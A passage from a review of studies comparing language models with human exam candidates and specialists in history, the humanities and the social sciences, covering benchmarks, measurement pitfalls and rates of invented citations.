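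Godoy also asked the models to label each question by the kind of thinking it needed. The models averaged 92.4% on questions they labelled as remembering and 69.7% on those they labelled as applying knowledge. On the applying questions, GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model, scored 39.8% and o3 Pro scored 97.6%. The models' own labels are a rough guide, but the pattern matches the Spanish one. The weaker models struggled to work things out, a problem the reasoning models had largely overcome.

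All twenty models beat the student baseline for ENEM 2024 in the humanities, languages and natural sciences, but GPT-4.1 Nano scored below it in mathematics. Godoy took that baseline from an earlier study, which seems, from its description, to be Locatelli and colleagues'. If so, the students took the 2022 exam and the models took a different one.

### Japanese and Polish exams in 2026

In Japan, mathematics is now among the models' best subjects. The Tokyo company LifePrompt gave ChatGPT the 2026 Common Test. According to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*, it averaged 97% over 15 subjects and got full marks in nine, including mathematics, chemistry, and politics and economy. Its weakest subject was Japanese, at 90%, but that still placed it in the top 4% of candidates, a band that required 171 marks out of 200.

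LifePrompt then tested models on the University of Tokyo's own exam papers, which require written answers. Teachers from Kawaijuku, a chain of preparatory schools, marked the answers. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that ChatGPT scored 503 out of 550 on the science track, where the best successful applicant scored 453, and 452 on the humanities track, where the best scored 434. These totals include the Common Test. In mathematics for science applicants, ChatGPT scored 120 out of 120, compared with 38 in LifePrompt's experiment a year earlier. Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* identifies the model as GPT-5.2 Thinking and reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 496 on the science track.

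ChatGPT's lead over the best applicant was 50 marks in science and 18 in the humanities. The gap has reversed since the ENEM study, but the two totals don't measure the two fields separately, because applicants on both tracks also sit mathematics, Japanese and English.

The humanities lead is also less secure. Markers are more likely to disagree about an essay on the causes of a war than about a mathematical proof, and the university's examiners marked the applicants while Kawaijuku's teachers marked the models. The lead of 18 marks is about 3% of the total, and a slightly stricter marker could remove much of it. Concealing which scripts came from a model may not help, because an experienced teacher might well recognise the differences in wording. When Locatelli and colleagues compared 61 Brazilian exam-style essays by people with essays by three models, a simple classifier identified the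 writer from word choice alone with 98% accuracy.

*Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), which tested models on the Polish school-leaving exam in history from 2023 to 2025, suggests that models and people find different questions hard. On the 2024 exam, the models did worst on question 7, averaging a quarter of the marks. That question is not among the four that the Polish exam board's reports list as hardest for candidates that year. The spread of human marks also differed more from each model's spread than any two models' spreads differed from each other. A model and a student with the same z-score in history may therefore know different things.

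### Leaked questions and perfect scores

Brazilian entrance exams are public, and some of the questions in Alvorada-Bench date from 1981. Godoy treats the scores as upper bounds because models may have been trained on both the questions and the answers. Sánchez Salido and colleagues chose questions from UNED because it doesn't normally release the answers. They also ran the same twelve models on comparable questions from MMLU, a public test, and the two sets of overall scores had a correlation of 0.98. This could mean that leaks help all models about equally, that the private questions were easier, or that variants of the private questions had circulated anyway. The researchers did find a few exams online with the right answers highlighted by hand. A correlation between overall scores also can't show whether leaks raise results in literature more than in mathematics.

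The Japanese results are stronger evidence on this point. Applicants took the exams in early 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, so the model can't have learned the answers in training.

Perfect scores create another difficulty. Nagano Prefecture's *令和８年度 長野県公立高等学校入学者選抜学力検査の結果について* gives the mean and standard deviation for each subject in the prefecture's 2026 high school entrance exam. The last column below shows the z-score of a hypothetical model with a perfect score.

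| Nagano 2026 | Mean | Standard deviation | z of a perfect paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social studies | 55.45 | 20.6 | +2.16 |
| Mathematics | 52.72 | 23.0 | +2.06 |
| Japanese | 65.87 | 17.4 | +1.96 |
| English | 54.92 | 24.1 | +1.87 |
| Science | 59.05 | 22.4 | +1.83 |

The imaginary model appears best at social studies and worst at science, though it made no mistakes in either. In 2025, candidates found social studies much easier, with a mean of 70.04 and a standard deviation of 18.7, so a perfect paper would have had a z-score of only 1.60. The model would seem to have improved by more than half a standard deviation in a year without changing. Once a model is near the top of the scale, differences between its z-scores reflect how candidates did on each exam, so ChatGPT's nine perfect papers in the Common Test can't be ranked by strength.

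### Which people to compare with

Exam candidates are an easy standard for a model trained on much of the internet, and estimates of their scores can be crude. *AGIEval* (2023), an early collection of entrance and professional exams, rescaled the marks of the average candidate and the top 1% on several exams to a 100-point scale. Its questions were all multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank, but some of the original exams, such as China's university entrance exam, also include essays, so the human scores can include work that the models were not given.

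Specialists are a harder comparison, and the best-known figures for them come from GPQA, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. It also reports that highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would give 25%.

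Many comparisons now apply those human scores to a different set of questions. Developers mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Artificial Analysis, on its page for Jackson and colleagues' test, gives 65% and 34% as the human scores on Diamond. But Diamond keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. By that rule, the checkers would score 100% on it and the outsiders below 50%, whatever their ability. OpenAI reports 93.2% on Diamond for GPT-5.2 Pro. Comparing this with 65% exaggerates the model's lead over specialists, and measuring the actual lead would require testing a new group of specialists on Diamond.

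*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) shows how much such selection can matter. Four people attempted each of 315 short tasks with pen and paper, and solved 80.3% of them on average. The exam excluded tasks that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with some others. The same people's accuracy on the remaining 136 tasks was 90.8%.

Phan and colleagues' results by subject for Humanity's Last Exam cover only models. Later papers sometimes quote a score for human experts, but such a score is a human baseline only if the paper identifies a group of people who answered the same questions. A score much above 85% would also be hard to reconcile with the organisers' own audit, in which experts disagreed with about 15% of the official answers.

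GPQA has no humanities questions, and non-experts with web access might do much better on some of these than on GPQA's science questions. For example, a chemist searching the web could trace the fake-barn case to Ginet, while a philosopher working from memory might credit Goldman. For arbitrary facts, access to sources can help more than expertise. A fair comparison therefore gives the specialist the same access to sources as the model, whether that is none or web search.

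Nobody is a specialist in everything, so an expert baseline across many subjects has to combine different people. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experimental results, matched each human participant to questions in their own area of biology, chemistry or physics. No individual could meet the standard this sets. Suppose, in an invented test of ten fields, that every specialist scores 80% in their own field and 25% in each of the other nine, for an average of 30.5%. A model that scores 60% in every field would score lower than the specialist in each one, but its overall score would be almost twice that of any person. Whether the model is "better than experts" therefore depends on whether it is compared with the specialists as a group or with any one of them.

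### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a single hypothetical person instead of a panel. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides that standard into ten abilities, following a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

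| Points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| History | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Social science | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Science | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| All general knowledge | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Avoiding hallucinations | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

On this scale, GPT-4 already had full marks for history and social science in 2023, and mathematics scores also reached full marks by 2025. The only point GPT-5 lost in general knowledge was for culture. The scale no longer shows a gap between history and mathematics, but it is too coarse to detect a small one.

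GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge but 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations. In a sample question for the hallucination score, the model has to describe Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, although he never fought there. This tests whether a model accepts a false premise, which is a different error from misremembering a rare date. But the two scores do show that a model can have the general knowledge of an educated adult and still describe events that never happened.

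Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are in English and come from particular cultures, that the knowledge questions cover only selected subjects, and that other weightings would be reasonable. Their "well-educated" person has mastered all the tested abilities, which is more than a college degree implies. They warn that companies may train on material close to known tests, and they recommend rewording the questions. They leave some grading to the judgement of whoever runs the test, so two graders could give different scores.

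*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with naming its comparison group precisely. The underlying theory of intelligence also predates the debate about AI. But the choices about how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight the results and what counts as a pass were made for AI, and the audit calls for disclosing them.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging, which lets a strength in one ability make up for a complete failure in another. Fourati replaces the ordinary average of the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ with

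M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores reduce the result more. Averaged over values of p from −1 to 1, GPT-5's score is 24%, compared with the ordinary average of 58% that Fourati gives. The drop is largely due to GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories, which has little to do with academic subjects. When Fourati raised that one score to 30% in a simulation, the total rose substantially. The objection still applies to the retrieval of knowledge, where GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10, all for fluency and none for accuracy.

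When a model is compared with a person on rare facts, the choice of person matters more than how the scores are calculated. Hendrycks and colleagues limit general knowledge to what most well-educated people know or have had the chance to learn, and their sample questions cover the Congress of Vienna and the end of the Cold War. A well-educated adult couldn't date a land dispute in a small nineteenth-century principality, so a model loses no marks on this test for getting the date wrong. A historian of the region might know the date, and would be much more likely than other educated adults to notice a false one.

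## Tests written by specialists in history and related fields

Since 2024, historians and scholars of literature and scripture have helped to build tests that require knowledge well beyond that of an educated adult. A low score on one of these tests can have several causes. A model may lack a fact, such as the date of a minor land dispute. It may attach a true statement to the wrong person, place or period. It may present one side of a dispute among historians as settled. Or it may have the information it needs but interpret it badly, for instance by misreading a text. Wrong attributions are long-tail hallucinations, and so are claims a model invents in place of facts it lacks. One-sided accounts and weak interpretation are different faults, which a model could have even if it had every fact in the literature.

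### Six hundred past societies

The Seshat Global History Databank has collected data since 2011 on how past societies organised themselves. In *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned 36,000 of the databank's entries into multiple-choice questions. The entries cover more than 600 societies, mostly between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. For even coverage, the Seshat project chose 35 areas, including Iceland, the Niger Inland Delta and the Chuuk Islands in the Pacific, and recorded the societies that occupied each area over time. Research assistants supervised by established academics worked through the scholarship and coded 383 variables, such as whether a society had writing. Each entry has a date range, an explanation and at least one reference.

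Each question names a society, a period and a feature, and the model must say whether the feature was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent. "Inferred" means that direct evidence is thin or missing but indirect evidence points one way. For example, a kingdom may have left no tax records, but its large standing army makes taxes very likely. Historians often rely on such inferences, but most datasets record only well-established facts. A model that answers "present" when the correct answer is "inferred present" is roughly right about the history but overstates the evidence.

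"Present" is the correct answer to 47% of the questions, so a program that always chose it would have an accuracy of 47% without knowing any history. Hauser and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of questions a model gets right among those whose correct answer is "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent", then

balanced accuracy = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

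A program that always answers "present" scores (100 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25%, the same as random guessing. Seven models were tested in August 2024, on both this test and a simpler version with only "present" and "absent" as answers.

| Model | Four choices (guessing: 25%) | Two choices (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.8% | 62.6% |
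| Llama 3 70B | 39.5% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.0% | 60.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 57.6% |

Scores depend a good deal on the measure used. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists plain accuracy of about 53% for both Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4-Turbo, only six points above a program that always answers "present".

Most of the models' failures look like missing facts. The distinction between evidence and inference was probably not their main problem, because they did not do much better once it was removed. After the same correction for guessing as in the Spanish exams, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score, GPT-4o scores 0.26 on both versions, and GPT-4-Turbo falls from 0.28 to 0.20. The failures aren't quite hallucinations in the ordinary sense, though, because the models could not answer "I don't know."

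Errors in the answer key can't explain much of the result. Experts had reviewed only 14,000 of the 36,000 entries, but the Seshat team expects a full review to change fewer than 5% of them. A bigger limitation is that no historians took the test. Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of experts, but the key combines the work of many specialists, and a single historian would be unlikely to match it.

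The models did best on the earliest periods. GPT-4-Turbo scored 55.3% for 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7% for 1500 to 2000 CE. The measure may exaggerate this decline. For 10,000 to 8000 BCE, two of the models scored exactly 33.3%, which is the expected score from guessing if only three of the four answers occur in that period. The later periods are a better guide because they have many more entries. GPT-4-Turbo's score stayed between 43.8% and 45.6% from 1000 BCE to 1500 CE and dropped only after that. Early questions may also be easier to reason out. A model can infer that a Neolithic village had no coins without having read about that village, but it can't infer as easily whether a seventeenth-century state had a certain kind of court.

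By region, GPT-4-Turbo scored highest on Latin America (49.2%) and lowest on Oceania (38.0%), with Sub-Saharan Africa at 42.6%. Europe came sixth of eight, at 44.4%, so the amount written about a region did not determine its score. Seshat also asks about obscure facts, which well-known regions have too. Other tests do find an advantage for the English-speaking world. *Lost in Historical Time?* cites HiBenchLLM, a 2025 test on which models did worse on history from outside the English-speaking world, including French history. An earlier French study, *Évaluation des capacités de réponse de larges modèles de langage* (2024), put historians' questions to ten models and found too few accurate answers, inconsistent replies and uneven handling of French.

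All these scores are for old models. PsyPost's *AI models struggle with expert level global history knowledge* reports that the team planned to test newer ones, but Stanford AIMS Lab still lists only seven models. The 46% score from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what a model of late 2026 knows about the Niger Inland Delta.

The choice of test can affect scores more than the choice of model. GPT-4-Turbo scored 46.0% on this test but had scored 95.8% on the high-school world history questions in MMLU. Hutchinson (2026) compared five history benchmarks in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* and found that scores fall sharply as tests move from Western to global topics, from leaked to unleaked questions, and from multiple-choice to open-ended answers.

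### The Chinese imperial examinations

For about 1,300 years, China selected officials through competitive examinations, the *keju*. *Can LLMs Act as Historians* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProHist-Bench, a test of 400 open-ended questions about this system. Ninety questions ask for the meaning of a term, such as *zhujuan*, the copy of a candidate's paper that a clerk made in red ink so that examiners couldn't favour people they knew. Another 150 ask for facts, such as how inspections at the entrance prevented cheating under the Qing dynasty. A further 120 call for reasoning, such as setting out what scholars have argued about the examinations and social change between the Tang and Song dynasties. The remaining 40 require the model to write as a candidate of the period. One asks for an "eight-legged essay", a rigidly structured composition on a line from the Confucian classics,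 in which the writer must avoid characters from emperors' names.

Six historians each wrote 100 questions with reference answers, drawing on 125 archives, monographs and articles. At least one other historian reviewed every question, two senior historians then checked the whole set, and the team dropped questions that were too easy or too contested to mark consistently. The historians had tried using language models to draft the answers, but the models struggled to supply the subjects that classical Chinese sentences omit, and they misunderstood terms and how events worked. The historians therefore wrote every answer themselves, sentence by sentence. People also get such details wrong. A sample question in the paper's English text gives 1749 as the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign, which was 1781, and a model would lose three points for that mistake.

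Each question has its own list of criteria, 27 on average, and each criterion is worth a set number of points. The score, which Gao and colleagues report as a percentage, is

rubric score = max(0, (points earned − penalty points) / points available)

An answer loses five points for inventing a reference and another five for misunderstanding a central term. DeepSeek-R1 applied the criteria because its marks agreed best with historians' marks on 50 sampled answers, with a correlation of 0.77. It also marked its own answers, which scored near the top.

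| Model | Terms | Facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 26.7 | 30.4 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 31.3 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (thinking) | 24.4 | 30.5 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 15.1 | 11.3 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 12.7 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 87.1 on the essays but averaged only 17.7 on the other three types. Nearly all the models mastered the structure of the eight-legged essay. That structure follows rules, while explaining what a certain official did in a certain century requires arbitrary facts. Essays lost 60 points for using a forbidden character, and Qwen3-235B got zero for one essay that broke the rules.

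Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro lost most of their points by leaving things out, since no type of penalty applied more than about 5% of the time. A score of 28 therefore doesn't mean that 72% of an answer was false. The judge is a language model with gaps in its own knowledge, so it may have missed some false statements, but omission was clearly the most common failure. For example, a correct but general definition of a term wouldn't mislead anyone, yet it earns few points because it lacks the details a historian would expect.

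The historians' case studies include hallucinations about rare facts. A model asked how the Ming dynasty punished exam cheats may omit or invent the names of specific punishments, and models make the same errors with the dates when official titles changed. When models misattribute something, they typically assign it to the wrong dynasty. *Huishi* became the standard term for the metropolitan examination under the Ming and Qing, but some models loosely equated it with the *shengshi* of the Tang and Song. The two terms name similar stages of the examination system centuries apart, and the mistake is hard to spot without already knowing the difference.

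Scores also varied by dynasty. The best models scored above 30 on the Tang, Song and Ming but often did far worse on the Liao and Jin, which left fewer written records. All of these questions are about history, so the pattern fits rarity better than a general weakness in the subject.

About twenty history professors and doctoral students also took the test, some from memory and some with access to sources. The models' scores here differ from those in the main results, so the comparison probably covers only some of the questions.

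| | Terms | Facts | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historians, from memory | 35.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 29.3 |
| Historians, with sources | 74.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.6 | 39.6 | 27.3 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.2 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 13.4 | 14.3 | 18.2 | 15.3 |

Working from memory, the historians scored slightly lower than the two best models overall and much lower on facts. Their scores doubled when they could consult their books. Giving the models passages from Chinese Wikipedia produced no similar gain and often lowered their scores, apparently because an encyclopedia seldom covers this material and the irrelevant passages made their answers worse. Searching Wikipedia is a weak substitute for a historian's knowledge of which archive or monograph to consult.

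Qwen3-235B scored 33.8 for reasoning, while the historians scored 31.0 from memory. This is hard to reconcile with Hutchinson's conclusion that historical reasoning is beyond current models. However, the results on combining different scholars' views do support that conclusion. Models met these criteria least often, mostly between 2% and 12% of the time and at most about 23%. For example, a good answer on the Tang and Song dynasties has to mention the historian Naitō Konan, who argued in the early twentieth century that society changed fundamentally between the two, and compare his view with others. A model may omit him because it lacks the fact or because it has learned his theory but presents it as plain history, and the score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

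### When reliable sources disagree

Estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population range from 50 million to over 150 million, so a test question that accepts only one number would count some reputable historians' estimates as wrong. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built ElephantBench, a closed-book test based on smaller disagreements of this kind.

Developers usually filter web text for quality before training on it. Pan and colleagues searched the text that such a filter discards, expecting it to hold facts that few other pages mention. One language model compared documents on the same subject and flagged pairs that gave incompatible answers to the same question. Another drafted questions from 4,127 of these conflicts. An agent with web access then looked for independent, authoritative support for both answers, and human reviewers did the final check. These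 checks left 1,094 questions. One question is what birth date "was reported" for Mother Teresa, and the answer key accepts both 26 and 27 August 1910.

| Model | Both accounts | One account | Neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.5% | 53.0% | 24.5% |
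| Gemma 4 E2B | 1.4% | 24.3% | 74.3% |

Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, did best of the 32 models. Outright failures were very rare among the highest-ranked models but made up most of the answers from the lowest-ranked. On these questions, the largest models of mid-2026 had almost stopped making up facts, and their remaining problem was one-sided answers.

The 2% doesn't represent the error rate for rare facts in general, since even the leading models give false answers more often on AA-Omniscience. ElephantBench kept a question only if the agent could find both answers in sources such as Wikipedia, which rules out facts that survive only in an archive. Having two acceptable answers also gives a model two ways to be right. An ordinary test with a single date in its key would count the other documented date as a hallucination, and some of the errors that models make on history questions elsewhere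 may be of this sort. The barn question is a mild case, since "Ginet devised it and Goldman published it" is a better answer than the single name in the key.

Pan and colleagues scored answers on whether they leave out an account, regardless of how confident they sound, so "Probably 26 August" and "26 August" get the same score. In two of their worked examples, a model with reasoning switched on treated one account as the consensus and dropped the other, presenting a contested matter as settled. How often this happens across the test is unknown.

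Giving only one account is not always a fault. Mother Teresa was born on 26 August and baptised on the 27th, which she regarded as her true birthday. A biographer would give the first date and perhaps explain the second. A model that listed the two dates as rival accounts would get full marks, but its answer would be less helpful than the biographer's.

Extra reasoning helped more here than it did on AA-Omniscience. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points, although it slightly lowered the share for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. Reasoning can apparently help a model retrieve a second stored answer after the more common one. Even so, for 206 of the questions, none of the 32 models gave both accounts.

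*Preserving Historical Truth* collects 500 politically contested events from 45 countries and pairs the established facts of each with a revisionist version that distorts or omits them. It uses 11 prompts for each event and finds that the share of revisionist answers from medium-sized models varies with the model, the country and the prompt. A model trained to offer two accounts of everything would wrongly give both versions of these events equal weight. Whether a model should report a disagreement depends on the evidence behind each side, so counting the accounts it mentions is not a sufficient test.

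### Literature and scripture

Tests of literary knowledge are much smaller. *Multilingual in Name Only* (2026), a study of Urdu, had three models write a story for each of 12 titles: four fables, three English classics and five works from the Urdu canon. GPT-5.4 then rated how closely the plots matched the originals, from 0 to 1. All three models scored 1.00 on "The Tortoise and the Hare", but scores for the Urdu works were practically zero.

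*Multilingual in Name Only* takes this as confirmation that the Urdu canon is absent from the training data. Five titles are too few to confirm that, and the books may instead have appeared in the data too rarely for a model to retain their plots. The contrast with the fable is still stark. The model lacks the real plot and invents one. Whether this is a hallucination depends on what the user wanted, since an original story under a famous title is false only if the model presents it as the real plot.

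Translation tests interpretation more directly, because the text is in front of the model. *PaliBench* (2026) compares ten models' translations of early Buddhist scriptures from Pali with versions by three respected translators. Eight of the models were closest to the same translator, Bodhi, in 63% to 74% of passages. Bodhi's renderings lie in the middle of the three, so any average-sounding translation would tend to resemble them. But Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro leaned more towards Sujato, the most distinctive of the three, so the pull towards the middle is avoidable. These translations may all be free of errors, but a reader sees only one conventional reading of a passage that scholars understand in several ways.

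*From Outliers to Errors* (2026) looks for actual mistakes in such translations. In one passage, the speakers promise to bind a man like a wild elephant with the snare of passion and bring him to their listener. In Claude's and Grok's translations, they threaten to bind the listener instead. Both models handled the words and the image correctly but misidentified the person to be captured. More facts about Buddhism might have made the right reading more obvious, but the error is one of weak interpretation rather than missing knowledge of rare facts.

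### Economics, society and politics

The social sciences have fewer specialist tests than the natural sciences. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work on reasoning models in 28 fields and scored each field from 0 to 3 for its specialised models and the benchmarks available to evaluate them. The social sciences and humanities averaged 1.6, and the physical sciences and engineering 2.32. The survey found no dedicated reasoning models for sociology, social anthropology or history. The scores probably understate the difference, because they only count publications and any count above six gets full marks.

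The closest substitutes are the relevant parts of the larger tests. In HiST-LLM, the weakness in economics and sociology is specific to one model. GPT-4-Turbo scored 50.1% on legal systems but only 39.4% on economies and 38.6% on social mobility, while GPT-4o scored 45.5%, 44.0% and 43.9%, a spread well within the margin of error.

ElephantBench shows a wider gap. Averaged over all 32 models, both accounts appeared in 38.7% of answers about people, organisations and events, but in only 12.0% of answers about government and civic affairs. Another 55.6% of the government answers gave one account, which leaves about 32% with no correct account or with a false one. These averages include many small models, and the best models would do much better. Questions about government often depend on details such as vote counts, which appear in far fewer documents than the lives of famous people. Answers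 about consumer products were worse still, with both accounts in only 6.2%. Like a town's election result, a product's price is an arbitrary number that few people write about.

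## Invented references and errors in real use

A scholarly reference consists almost entirely of arbitrary facts. Someone who followed Goldman's barn argument still couldn't work out that it appeared in volume 73 of *The Journal of Philosophy*. Every discipline uses references, so researchers can set a model the same task in philosophy, finance and engineering. They also don't need a specialist to check the results, because they only have to find out whether each cited work exists.

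In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a typical invented reference in a paper from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The reference credits "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" to Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. No such article exists, but the title, names and journal all look plausible.

The figures below count only invented references. They leave out cases where an author cites a real work for a claim it doesn't contain, an error that is probably more common and is much harder to detect.

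### Asking models for references

In the summer of 2023, Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write introductions to ten academic papers, five on biomedical topics and five on philosophy and psychology. They report in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References* (2024) that 40 of the 55 references in the natural sciences were to real works (72.7%), as were 36 of the 47 in the humanities (76.6%). Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points worse for the humanities to 21 points better. The researchers also left out highly specialised topics, where a gap would be most likely to appear.

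The gap was large for DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers register for articles and some books. GPT-3.5 gave the correct DOI for 32.7% of its references in the natural sciences and 8.5% of those in the humanities. But the prompt asked for a DOI with every reference, and humanities scholars often cite books that have none, so any DOI the model supplied for such a book was bound to be wrong. Journals in the natural sciences also adopted DOIs earlier, so more of their correct codes would have been in the training text. The gap therefore reflects publishing customs at least as much as the model's knowledge of the humanities.

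Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared more and less studied topics within one field. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o to review the research on major depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. GPT-4o wrote a general review of each disorder and a narrower one on digital treatments, and the researchers searched for all 176 references.

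| Invented references | General review | Digital treatments | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

The share of invented references was almost five times as high for the two less-studied disorders as for depression, even though the discipline, the model and the wording stayed the same. This is good evidence that rarity matters by itself. Among the real references, every detail was correct in 64% of those on depression but only 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder.

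The results for individual cells are less consistent. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, about a dozen have tested them for binge eating disorder, and even fewer have tested them for body dysmorphic disorder. Binge eating disorder had the most invented references, though body dysmorphic disorder should have had the most if only the amount of research mattered. Each cell contains the references from a single review, so one unusual output could explain this.

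Language models also invent references in economics. For *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024) wrote prompts for every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s classification. More than 30% of GPT-3.5's references didn't exist, and GPT-4 did only slightly better. References became less reliable as the prompts became more specific. GPT-3.5's rate is only a little above the rates calculated from Mugaanyi and colleagues' results for the same model, which are 27% in the natural sciences and 23% in the humanities, although the prompts were different.

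In April 2025, the economists gave GPT-4o the same prompts with web search turned on. At least a third of its references still weren't real, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025). It also cited lower-quality sources such as the website Investopedia, although the prompt asked for published papers. One reader, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Hallucination as a User Error* (2025), objected that the team had tested only GPT-4o, which the reader hardly ever used. That is a fair objection to any general claim about models in 2025. But in finance, a neighbouring field, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did no better than GPT-4o. Erdem, Hassett and Egriboyun, in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Chatbots in Financial Literature*, measured hallucination rates of 21.3% for o1-preview and 20.0% for GPT-4o.

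### Differences within the sciences

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten small and mid-sized models. In a check against three databases, 26.6% of the references failed in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedical research, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes the differences to AI researchers posting their work freely online, while structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals, which appear less often in the training text. References also failed more often when the prompt asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025 (74.1%) than when it asked for the most important and influential papers (55.0%).

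These percentages can't all describe the same references. The failure rate for the whole collection is 41.7%, and two groups that together make up a whole can't both have a higher rate than the whole. The probable explanation is that the total includes prompts in which models chose five papers from a list of real ones, which left them little to invent. The prompts that relied on memory asked for at least eight papers. If both kinds of prompt were equally common, references from memory would make up 8/13 of the total. The average of the two failure rates is about 64.6%, so

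8/13 × 64.6% ≈ 40%

which is close to the actual 41.7%. The field results must include the lists of real papers as well, since even structural engineering's 50.1% is below the lower of the two rates for references from memory. In every field, the models probably invented more from memory than the published rate suggests.

Strict matching probably overstated the number of invented references. Naser's program scored each reference from 0 to 100 for its similarity to a real work, and counted anything below 80 as a hallucination. In a sample of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, a web search confirmed 71 as real. Counting all references in that range as real lowers the failure rate for the whole collection from 41.7% to about 17%, so more than half of the "hallucinations" were probably real works with garbled or incomplete details. The lower threshold might also change the ranking of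 fields, because models have more chances to make mistakes in fields with longer paper titles.

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked about 332,000 of them. On average, models invented 28.8% of the references in computation and language, the area that covers language models, and 80.2% in digital libraries. This 51-point range within one discipline is far wider than any difference between the sciences and humanities in the studies above. A study that compared only digital libraries with philosophy might therefore conclude that models are weak in computing as a whole.

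The share of invented references also rose with the date the models gave, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. Few or no pages about the newest papers could have been in the training text. The references that recurred most often across repeated runs were famous papers such as the one that introduced U-Net, a widely used method for analysing images.

The wording of the request also affects the result. Naser's control prompt told models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 answers contained invented references. This shows only that the models followed the instruction, though Naser concludes from it that models invent references only when asked for references. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) compares 36 documents from four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. Documents written under stricter citation requirements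 had more invalid references, while those written from looser prompts more often made unsupported claims about concepts. Answers without citations can still be wrong, and their errors are harder to count.

### Inventions in 2.5 million papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references to find out how many invented ones authors fail to catch before publishing. The references came from papers dated January 2020 to August 2025 in three archives of preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review, and one archive of published articles.

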